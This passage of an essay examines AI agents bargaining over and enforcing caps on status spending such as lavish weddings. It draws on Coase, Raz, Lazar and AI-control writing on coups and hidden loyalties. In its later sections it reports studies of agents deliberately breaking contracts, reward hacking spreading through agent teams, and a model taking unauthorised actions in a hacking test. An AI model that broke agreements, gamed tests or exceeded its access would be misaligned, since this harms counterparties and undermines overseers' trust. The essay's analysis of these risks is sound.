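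Krier has several replies to the related problem of holdouts, people who demand an absurd price because nothing can happen without them. In his example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building and has to compensate the neighbours. The homeowners form a bargaining club, and each privately enters the least they would accept. Software then makes the developer one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that overstating this minimum is pointless, because it might prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway.

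This works less well if everyone must agree, because a common price then has to equal the highest figure any homeowner entered. If 99 homeowners would accept 1,000 each and one demands 20,000, the developer must pay 2 million, instead of the 119,000 it would take to pay each homeowner their own figure. The homeowner with the highest figure also has a reason to raise it, since that raises the price.

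Krier's second safeguard is an annual fee based on the price people claim. At 5 per cent, a family that says it would need 20,000 to accept a wedding cap pays 1,000 a year, while one that says 2,000 pays 100. The fee would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge a family that really does love big weddings for saying so. Somebody would also need the authority to collect it from families that never joined the scheme. Krier also suggests making a group that blocks a project compensate everyone who loses by it, which raises the same problem of authority.

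For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would drop bids and give everyone an equal vote. A wedding cap seems to belong in this category. Voting removes the veto and stops the rich from outbidding everyone else, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Six families that each gain 100 could outvote five that each lose 3,000. Voting also binds people who voted against the cap, so the cap's supporters can no longer say that everyone agreed.

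### Threats and secret payments

Paying people not to show off gives them a reason to threaten it. Suppose a family intends to hold a plain wedding, but its neighbours would lose 8,000 if a lavish one outshone them. The family can announce a lavish wedding and ask the neighbours for 5,000 to cancel it. Coase saw that a cattle-raiser might enlarge a herd, or a farmer might plant worthless crops, to extract a bigger payment. He thought such manoeuvres would not affect the final size of the herd. People can still waste money on them before the deal, for instance if the family pays a venue to make its threat believable.

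AI agents that can bargain easily can also make this kind of threat easily. An influencer's agent could contact 10,000 people and offer not to show them photographs of yachts for a month if they each pay a small fee. The recipients' agents could refuse on principle to pay for restraint, though each would have a reason to make an exception when the threat seemed real. A pact in which families only exchange promises is safer, because nobody earns anything by making threats.

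Agents could also help the rich buy status. McAdams argued that paying neighbours to look worse tends to fail, because everyone knows why the payer looks good. Confidential deals between agents would remove that obstacle. Suppose a rich family secretly pays its neighbours 3,000 to hold a plain wedding while it holds a lavish one. Compared with two lavish weddings, the rich family gains 5,000 and the neighbours gain 1,000. Both families agreed, but the result resembles the old laws that reserved luxuries for the nobility. The neighbours could then pay the rich family to hold a plain wedding too, but a poor family may need to keep the money.

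Krier accepts that wealth affects what people can bid, and that a society must decide who has which rights before anyone bargains. He would begin with existing law and change it democratically. He also proposes public vouchers so that everyone can afford a decent agent, and expects agents to become so cheap that a billionaire's would be little better than anyone else's, as with phones. But Shahidi and colleagues argue that if an agent performs better with more computing power, people will spend more on computing power when more is at stake, at least until the extra power stops helping.

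### Rules designed by AI

An AI system could design the rules for all families instead of negotiating for each one. This is a form of mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested people produce a desired result.

In 2020 researchers at the software company Salesforce published the AI Economist, a simulation in which workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. An AI planner set income tax rates and shared out the revenue equally. Its score was equality multiplied by total income. The planner and the workers both learned by trial and error, and the workers learned to dodge tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher than a leading formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. But when people played a version of the game, the AI's taxes balanced equality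 and income only about as well as Saez's formula.

DeepMind's Democratic AI, published in 2022, let people judge rules for dividing money. Players with unequal amounts of money chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before it was divided among them. The researchers trained an AI system on simulated players who behaved and voted like real ones, and asked it to find a way of dividing the fund that would win votes. The resulting rule took account of how much each player could afford to give, and returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half of what they had. Real players preferred this rule to several standard alternatives, including equal shares.

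Two studies from 2025 extended both approaches. In one, some of the same DeepMind researchers trained an AI to lend from a common pool that would run dry if too few people gave anything back. The AI temporarily gave less to people who kept everything, and the pool lasted longer than under simpler rules. The researchers then wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players preferred it to the AI's. The LLM Economist replaced Salesforce's simulated workers with up to a hundred language-model characters based on American census data, and used another language model to propose the taxes.

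Agents have also begun to write their own rules. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes an ARIA-funded project in which two agents that didn't trust each other negotiated contracts and turned them into programs on a blockchain, a shared record that neither could alter alone. Marro hopes to extend this to groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents.

None of these projects set out to study status competition. The simulated workers in the Salesforce project built houses, but they cared only about their own money and effort, not about whose house was bigger. A planner with the same score would count a race to hold lavish weddings as a success because it raises total spending. Researchers could easily make simulated people care about rank, but they would have to choose how much. Survey estimates vary widely, and the AI's tax would depend heavily on the figure they chose.

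### Whether an agent keeps its word

Today's agents don't reliably keep agreements unless they have a reason to. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol on supply contracts, such as a catering deal with weekly payments and deliveries. They told each agent to get the best result for its own side. Depending on the model and its role, the agents broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games against partners programmed to cooperate unless cheated. GPT-5.6-Sol was the worst as a customer, and typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived.

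The agents broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet, so confusion alone doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate. Telling the agents not to cheat, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between about 3 and 13 per cent, but also reduced their earnings. A family that wants the best deal therefore has a reason to leave out the instruction not to cheat, which is why the wedding pact needs a deposit.

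Deposits are one way to make an AI system's promise believable. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* reviews several others, mostly for much more powerful systems. The table applies these methods to weddings.

| Commitment device | How it would work in a wedding pact | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable code** | Agents inspect one another's programs before signing | Neural networks are hard to interpret, and a family can change its instructions |
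| **Arbitrator** | A more capable system judges which agents mean to comply | It may be expensive, and everyone has to trust it |
| **Network of trust** | Agents vouch for others they know well | One bad judgement can mislead the rest |
| **Automatic device** | A program releases or forfeits each deposit | It can't handle surprises, and someone must tell it what happened |
| **Delegation** | The family gives control of the budget to an agent that cares only about the cap | The family may be able to take control back |
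| **Reputation** | Other families shut out anyone who cheated before | It is weak when one event matters more than all later ones |

Automatic devices have trouble verifying whether people kept an agreement. A blockchain program, for example, can hold 3,000 and pay it out exactly as the contract specifies, but it can't detect whether there were ice sculptures at the reception.

Leskelä also argues that promises to cooperate may be easier to make believable than threats. Proving an intention often takes help from the other side, and people have little reason to help someone threaten them. Nor will a lawyer draw up an enforceable contract that obliges a kidnapper to kill a hostage. Similarly, a deposit service could accept promises to hold a plain wedding and refuse threats to hold a lavish one unless the neighbours pay. The exceptions are simple automatic devices, such as a non-refundable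 payment to a venue, which make a threat believable without anyone's help.

### The family's agent and the enforcer

A family could also have its own agent hold it to its promise. Krier describes a similar arrangement for food, in which a health insurer offers a discount to people who let their agents discourage them from buying sugary products. In the wedding pact, the family could tell its agent to refuse to make lavish bookings until the agreement ends. The agent would need to know only its own family's plans, and it would be following the family's instruction. But this enforcement is weak, since the family can ring the florist itself or switch to another agent.

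A separate enforcer serves all the families. It holds the deposits, receives the monitoring results and decides whether a breach occurred. It can penalise a family that has stopped cooperating, which the family's own agent can't do. It therefore has more power than the agent and needs to be impartial, whereas the agent should take the family's side in a dispute.

Families might find it convenient for one company to both negotiate and enforce their agreement. But before signing, a family may tell its agent how much it would pay for a bigger party, or that it is thinking of holding a second one abroad. If the same system later decides whether the family forfeits its deposit, what the family said could influence that decision. Families that foresee this will tell their agents less, and the agents will then be worse at finding terms that everyone can accept.

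## Who controls the enforcer

Families can withhold secrets that an enforcer might use in a dispute, but if it keeps their deposits, they need somebody else to make it return the money. In a town with working courts, a judge can do that. If the enforcer is the government, or an AI system that several governments have placed outside their own control, nobody may be able to. The right to enforce a limit on status spending therefore depends partly on who can stop the enforcer from misusing its power.

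### Consent, votes and good results

The rich landowner who threatened to penalize two families for lavish weddings failed Locke's test of consent but nearly passed Raz's test of helping people act on reasons they already have. Both accounts include further details that matter for an AI enforcer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke applied his test to how an authority behaves as well as to how it began. He thought an authority that suspends natural law, the moral rules he believed bind everyone, is illegitimate whatever its subjects have agreed to. John Simmons, a contemporary follower of Locke, separates the question of whether having an enforcer is better than having none from the question of whether a particular enforcer may give orders to particular people. He thinks only those people's actual consent can settle the second question. On this view, a company whose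 AI would run a wedding cap very well has no more right to impose it than the landowner has.

Democratic accounts give people an equal say instead of a veto. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that laws are legitimate only if citizens take an active part in justifying them, and that nobody can represent another person's will. On this view, families would still need to vote even if an AI system could predict every vote perfectly. Rousseau's standard seems to rule out elected parliaments too, but a milder version accepts representatives as long as voters can remove them.

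For Raz, a legitimate order replaces the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. A family that accepts the cap's authority doesn't balance it against the pleasure of a bigger party, because whoever set the cap has already taken that pleasure into account. Kirby's *The Service Conception* lists an independence condition among Raz's requirements, which protects matters that it is better for people to decide for themselves. Choosing a spouse is surely one of these, but it is less clear whether choosing the size of the wedding is.

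People may also need to know that an authority meets these conditions. Placani criticises Raz's account on this ground in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, while Kirby asks whether the account contains such a requirement at all. If it does, an AI enforcer could be reliable and still lack authority, because families outside the company that built it may have no good way to tell whether it is reliable. Raz concedes in *The Problem of Authority* that the account may look too thin, and the landowner does nearly meet its conditions.

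### Lazar on power that people can't inspect

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) asks three questions about the power that computer systems give to those who control them: what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it. Showing that the power produces good results answers only the first question. Lazar thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, because they can't be the dictator's equals or govern themselves.

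Lazar adds that people must be able to find out whether someone is using power properly. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record of the result. The next day, a stranger claims to be a constable and tells someone to pick up some litter. The stranger may be telling the truth but can't prove it. Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to give the constables any authority.

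Lazar wants explanations of an AI enforcer's decisions to show which rule the system applied, what evidence it used, whether a slight change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people were responsible. The explanations don't have to cover every detail of the model. The whole community is owed these explanations, since everyone has an interest in how the enforcer uses its power.

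One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a more effective drug over one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that medicine has controlled trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and a shared interest in the patient's recovery. Governments and platforms often lack all three. This favours simple rules for a wedding cap. Anyone with the receipts can check whether a wedding's total exceeds 4,000, but no independent fact would show whether a program was right to classify the wedding as lavish.

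### Four enforcers compared

Together, these accounts suggest three tests for an enforcer whose rule would do some good:

- **Source:** Did the people who must obey the rule authorise this enforcer, and can they withdraw the authority?
- **Procedure:** Does it apply public rules consistently, show its evidence and let people challenge a decision?
- **Limits:** Does it have only the powers that the agreement requires, and can anyone stop it from taking more?

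| Enforcer | Source | Procedure | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A village that shuns overspenders** | The villagers, though some had little choice | Everyone knows the rule, but nobody has to hear the family's side | No force, but shunning affects a family's whole social life |
| **A social media platform** | Its terms of service and government pressure | Vague guidelines and few explanations | Covers only what people post |
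| **A state** | Elections, where they are free | Laws and courts, where officials obey them | A constitution, if judges can uphold it |
| **A global AI enforcer** | The leaders who made the deal | Possibly very consistent, but hard to check | Whatever the deal says, with no outside power to uphold it |

Platforms also have an incentive to enforce rules too strictly, as Lazar illustrates with copyright. Governments usually protect platforms from liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly. Because platforms risk a lawsuit if they remove too little and almost nothing if they remove too much, they delete material that the law allows, in effect rewriting copyright law without anyone's permission. A platform ordered to suppress displays of wealth would have the same incentive to delete an ordinary wedding video.

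A well-run democracy does best overall, but it could also use the information it collects for the widest range of other purposes. A village has fewer other uses for what it learns, and its members can at least argue with the people who shun them.

### What AI could do better

Human inspectors recognise important people and accept bribes, but a program has no use for money. Suppose a lavish wedding is certain to bring a penalty of 3,000, which is enough to keep both families' weddings plain. If a human inspector will ignore a violation for 1,000, a family again gains by breaking the rule. Both families then hold lavish weddings and pay the bribe, ending up at −11,000 each, which is worse than having no rule.

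The people who maintain the program can still be bribed, and one bribe to an engineer could exempt hundreds of families. But the engineer would have to change something, and a log that nobody can alter would record the change, whereas an inspector can stay away from a party without leaving a trace.

Software can also learn less than a person would. An inspector at a reception sees who came and hears what they talk about. A program can add up the receipts and delete them, or check a cryptographic proof without seeing the receipts.

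Perhaps the most important advantage of AI enforcement is that it could make promises believable. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, tested the idea that people who can bargain freely will agree on efficient policies, whoever holds power. Players did better when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when one side had more of them than the other. Forethought, a research group, suggests in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that advanced AI could serve as an arbiter that both sides trust, which would allow deals that are now impossible. The experiment supports the claim that commitment helps, but it can't show whether an arbiter with real power would stay honest, because no player could take control of the experiment.

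### Why rulers can't bind themselves

The economist Daron Acemoglu explained in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why bargains with rulers tend to fail. Suppose a ruler's policy costs the citizens far more than the ruler gains from it. They could offer to pay the ruler to give up power. But if the ruler leaves first, the citizens no longer have a reason to pay. If they pay first, the ruler can keep both the money and the power. Two companies could ask a court to enforce such a bargain, but no court has authority over the ruler.

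The wedding pact has a small version of this problem. Suppose ten families leave deposits totalling 30,000 with an operator who earns 1,000 a year for looking after them. At 5 per cent interest, earning 1,000 a year for ever is worth 20,000 today, so a completely selfish operator would gain more by taking the deposits. The families can rely on the operator mainly because they can go to the police. If the operator also controlled the police, the families would have to rely on the operator's promise alone.

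An AI system might solve Acemoglu's problem if a ruler who made a promise could hand power to it, and it would refuse the ruler's later order to break that promise.

### "Freeing Thucydides"

The 2026 essay *freeing thucydides*, presented as speculative, applies this idea to rival states. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. The essay argues that such wars happen because states hide what they know and can't trust one another's promises.

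An unenforceable promise can lead to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and each has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40 from a war, so an even split would be better for both. But one state is growing and will soon have an 80 per cent chance of winning. It could then expect 70 from a war, so it would demand at least 70 and leave the other with 30 at most. The declining state does better by fighting now, for an expected 40, although both would prefer an even split that lasted.

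According to the essay, an AI system in control of weapons could guarantee that the split lasted, because it could follow a set of rules indefinitely. The rivals could train the system together, keep it in joint custody, or inspect each other's AI. Leaders would only have to trust it enough to prefer the deal to a war. This trust would probably come fairly easily, according to the essay, because the AI systems recommending the deal would already be running their countries' armies and economies.

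That may be dependence more than trust, since a leader in this position might have no independent way to check the advice. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that problems of information and commitment are especially likely between AI and people, because AI systems' abilities are hard to measure and their workings hard to interpret. A reader of the essay objected that, as the stakes rise, a side that fears losing may attack instead of negotiating.

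The essay warns that a settlement serves whoever holds power when it is made. If the AI systems are loyal to political leaders instead of their countries, the leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. Unlike past empires and their rulers, this enforcer would have no rivals and would not die. The essay also predicts that small agreements will grow into comprehensive ones and leaves open whether they would cover cultural change, so an enforcer that began by policing missile agreements could end up deciding how people may dress or celebrate.

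Such an enforcer would do badly if judged by the source of its authority. Thomas Hobbes might have accepted it, because he thought people make a ruler legitimate by promising to obey, even under threat. John Locke would have required everyone else's consent.

The argument also works less well for status than for weapons, because people competing for rank often value each other's losses for their own sake. The essay notes that such rivals may have nothing to bargain over, but dismisses the case as contrived. Two families that cared only about outshining each other, and not about money, would gain nothing from plain weddings. The families in the wedding example gain only because each also wants to keep the 6,000.

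### When nobody can refuse an order

Critics of AI enforcement worry most that the system could be used for other purposes. A program that looks for payments to florists can look for payments to a banned newspaper without collecting any new data. Tajikistan extended its law on celebrations from wedding budgets to headscarves, even though officials had to enforce it in person.

Software could also hide favouritism. Sumptuary laws had to name the knights they exempted, but a program could ignore a mayor's family without anyone outside knowing. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe similar dangers on a national scale. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, someone could build in a secret loyalty, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

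Their report argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, and that AI could replace those people. Florence faced this limit when it struggled to staff its sumptuary board. Suppose a ruler needs 100 officials to carry out an unjust order, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the ruler instead uses 100 identical copies of one AI model, and they all respond in the same way, the chance that none refuses is 95 per cent.

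Real officials influence one another, so the difference is smaller than this suggests. Some also refuse orders for bad reasons, such as protecting a friend. Developers could train an AI system to refuse unjust orders more reliably than people do. But someone would have to decide which orders count as unjust, and a single mistake or hidden instruction would affect every copy of the system.

Permanence makes these problems worse. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that circumstances change enough to make a good cap harmful, the chance over 50 years is about 64 per cent.

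It is therefore hard to decide who may change the rules of an enforcer that can bind a ruler. If nobody can change them, its promises are believable but its mistakes are permanent, whereas anyone who can change them can also break the promises. The usual compromise is to let a large majority of the people concerned change the rules. A promise is then only as strong as that majority is hard to assemble, which is probably strong enough for a wedding pact.

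### How reliable AI enforcers would be

An honest designer could still end up with an unreliable enforcer. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to see whether cheating spreads among them. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but they were told not to write code just to pass the faulty test.

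When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, the rate was 94 per cent among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

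Three AI agents might enforce a cap on wedding spending, with one adding up receipts, another examining complaints and a third releasing deposits. If one closed a case without checking it and the others saw that nobody objected, they might start doing the same, which would make them a poor check on one another.

Vaid also found ways to limit the spread. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings. Most of the influence disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the previous one, which suggests using a new agent for each wedding. The choice of model matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments,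 so we can't tell from the results how often agents would start cheating in an office that handled deposits.

Agents sometimes go beyond their task as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking, so the figure is little evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work. The incident still suggests that an enforcer should have technical limits, such as access only to wedding receipts, as well as written instructions.

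Outsiders also have trouble checking a developer's assurances. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden goals. It acknowledged that the models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They lacked the level of access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators, so they had to judge the company's reasoning from its own account of the evidence.

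Anthropic bases its argument partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, but it also warns that abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Enforcing a treaty between rival armies would require a far more capable system than adding up receipts does, and the more capable a system is, the harder it is to rule out that it could deceive its overseers.

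METR's position also shows how an overseer can depend on the organisation it oversees. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, though it redacted nothing. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust. That would be harder to accept if the system under review could fine them.

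### What each safeguard leaves undone

| Safeguard | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Expiry date** | A rule that outlives its support | Abuse before the date, or routine renewal |
| **Exit** | Holding people to terms they reject | Mistreating those who can't afford to leave |
| **Appeal** | Wrong decisions and secret evidence | Unjust rules that the enforcer applies correctly |
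| **Divided control** | One person seizing the system or ordering an exemption | Collusion between the people who share control |
| **Open rules** | Hidden exemptions | Open exemptions, or software that differs from the published rules |
| **AI bound by law** | Orders that break the agreement | Bad laws, loopholes and other AI systems without the same limits |

Some safeguards weaken others. An expiry date makes stealing the 30,000 more tempting, because an operator on a five-year contract at 1,000 a year has future pay worth only about 4,300 today. The families can reduce the temptation by holding back part of the pay until the contract ends, or by collecting each deposit only when a wedding is near.

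A right to leave can undermine an agreement to limit wedding spending if a family can use it the week before its own wedding. Requiring a year's notice would prevent this and still let people leave. If the enforcer is global, however, people can't move anywhere outside its reach.

Divided control can be a strong protection against corruption if those sharing it are independent. Suppose five people hold keys to the system and any three can change its rules. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are is about 0.9 per cent. But if a mayor appoints all five, they may act like one person. Similarly, five copies of the same AI model could share a weakness.

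Publishing exactly how the system detects breaches helps people evade it. The enforcer can instead publish the cap, the penalties and any exemptions, and let independent inspectors examine the detection methods in private.

*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea of law-bound AI to agreements between states. Each state's agents would follow its orders except when an order would break a particular treaty. A similar agent in a town would add up wedding receipts for the mayor but refuse to search them for political donations. The proposal is meant to make a state's commitments verifiable without intrusive monitoring of everything its agents do. But other states would still have to confirm that the state was using these agents rather than others. The agents would also have to interpret vague wording, and they would enforce an unfair treaty as faithfully as a fair one.

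### Whether plain weddings are worth the risk

Preventing a war could justify giving an enforcer powers that would be too risky to grant for limiting wedding spending. Suppose a cap saves a family 6,000 on one wedding every 20 years, or 300 a year on average, and that each family would lose the equivalent of 300,000 if someone captured the enforcer and used it to rule. An annual risk of capture above 0.1 per cent would outweigh the gain from the cap, even if families didn't shift their status competition to something else. If the enforcer instead removed a 1 per cent annual risk of a war that would cost each family 1,000,000, it would be worth 10,000 a year to each family, enough to offset an annual risk of capture of up to about 3.3 per cent.

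These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such risks precisely. But the gap between the two cases is wide, and it would probably widen if the calculation included milder ways to reduce status spending. Taxes, small deposits and voluntary pacts can each reduce it somewhat. Rival states have fewer alternatives, so an enforcer that controls weapons deserves more serious consideration in their case, despite the danger that its power could become permanent.

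Limiting status competition also rarely requires a global enforcer, because people mostly compare themselves with those close to them. The very rich and online celebrities are exceptions, but ordinary families could make a pact with their neighbours without involving anyone else. Someone who captured the enforcer of such a pact could do little more than steal 30,000 and read some catering bills.

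If governments created a powerful AI enforcer to prevent war, they might find it convenient to have it enforce limits on luxury too. The extra cost would be small, since the system would already exist. But the AI would need access to families' spending, which has nothing to do with weapons, and anyone who later captured the system would have that information too.
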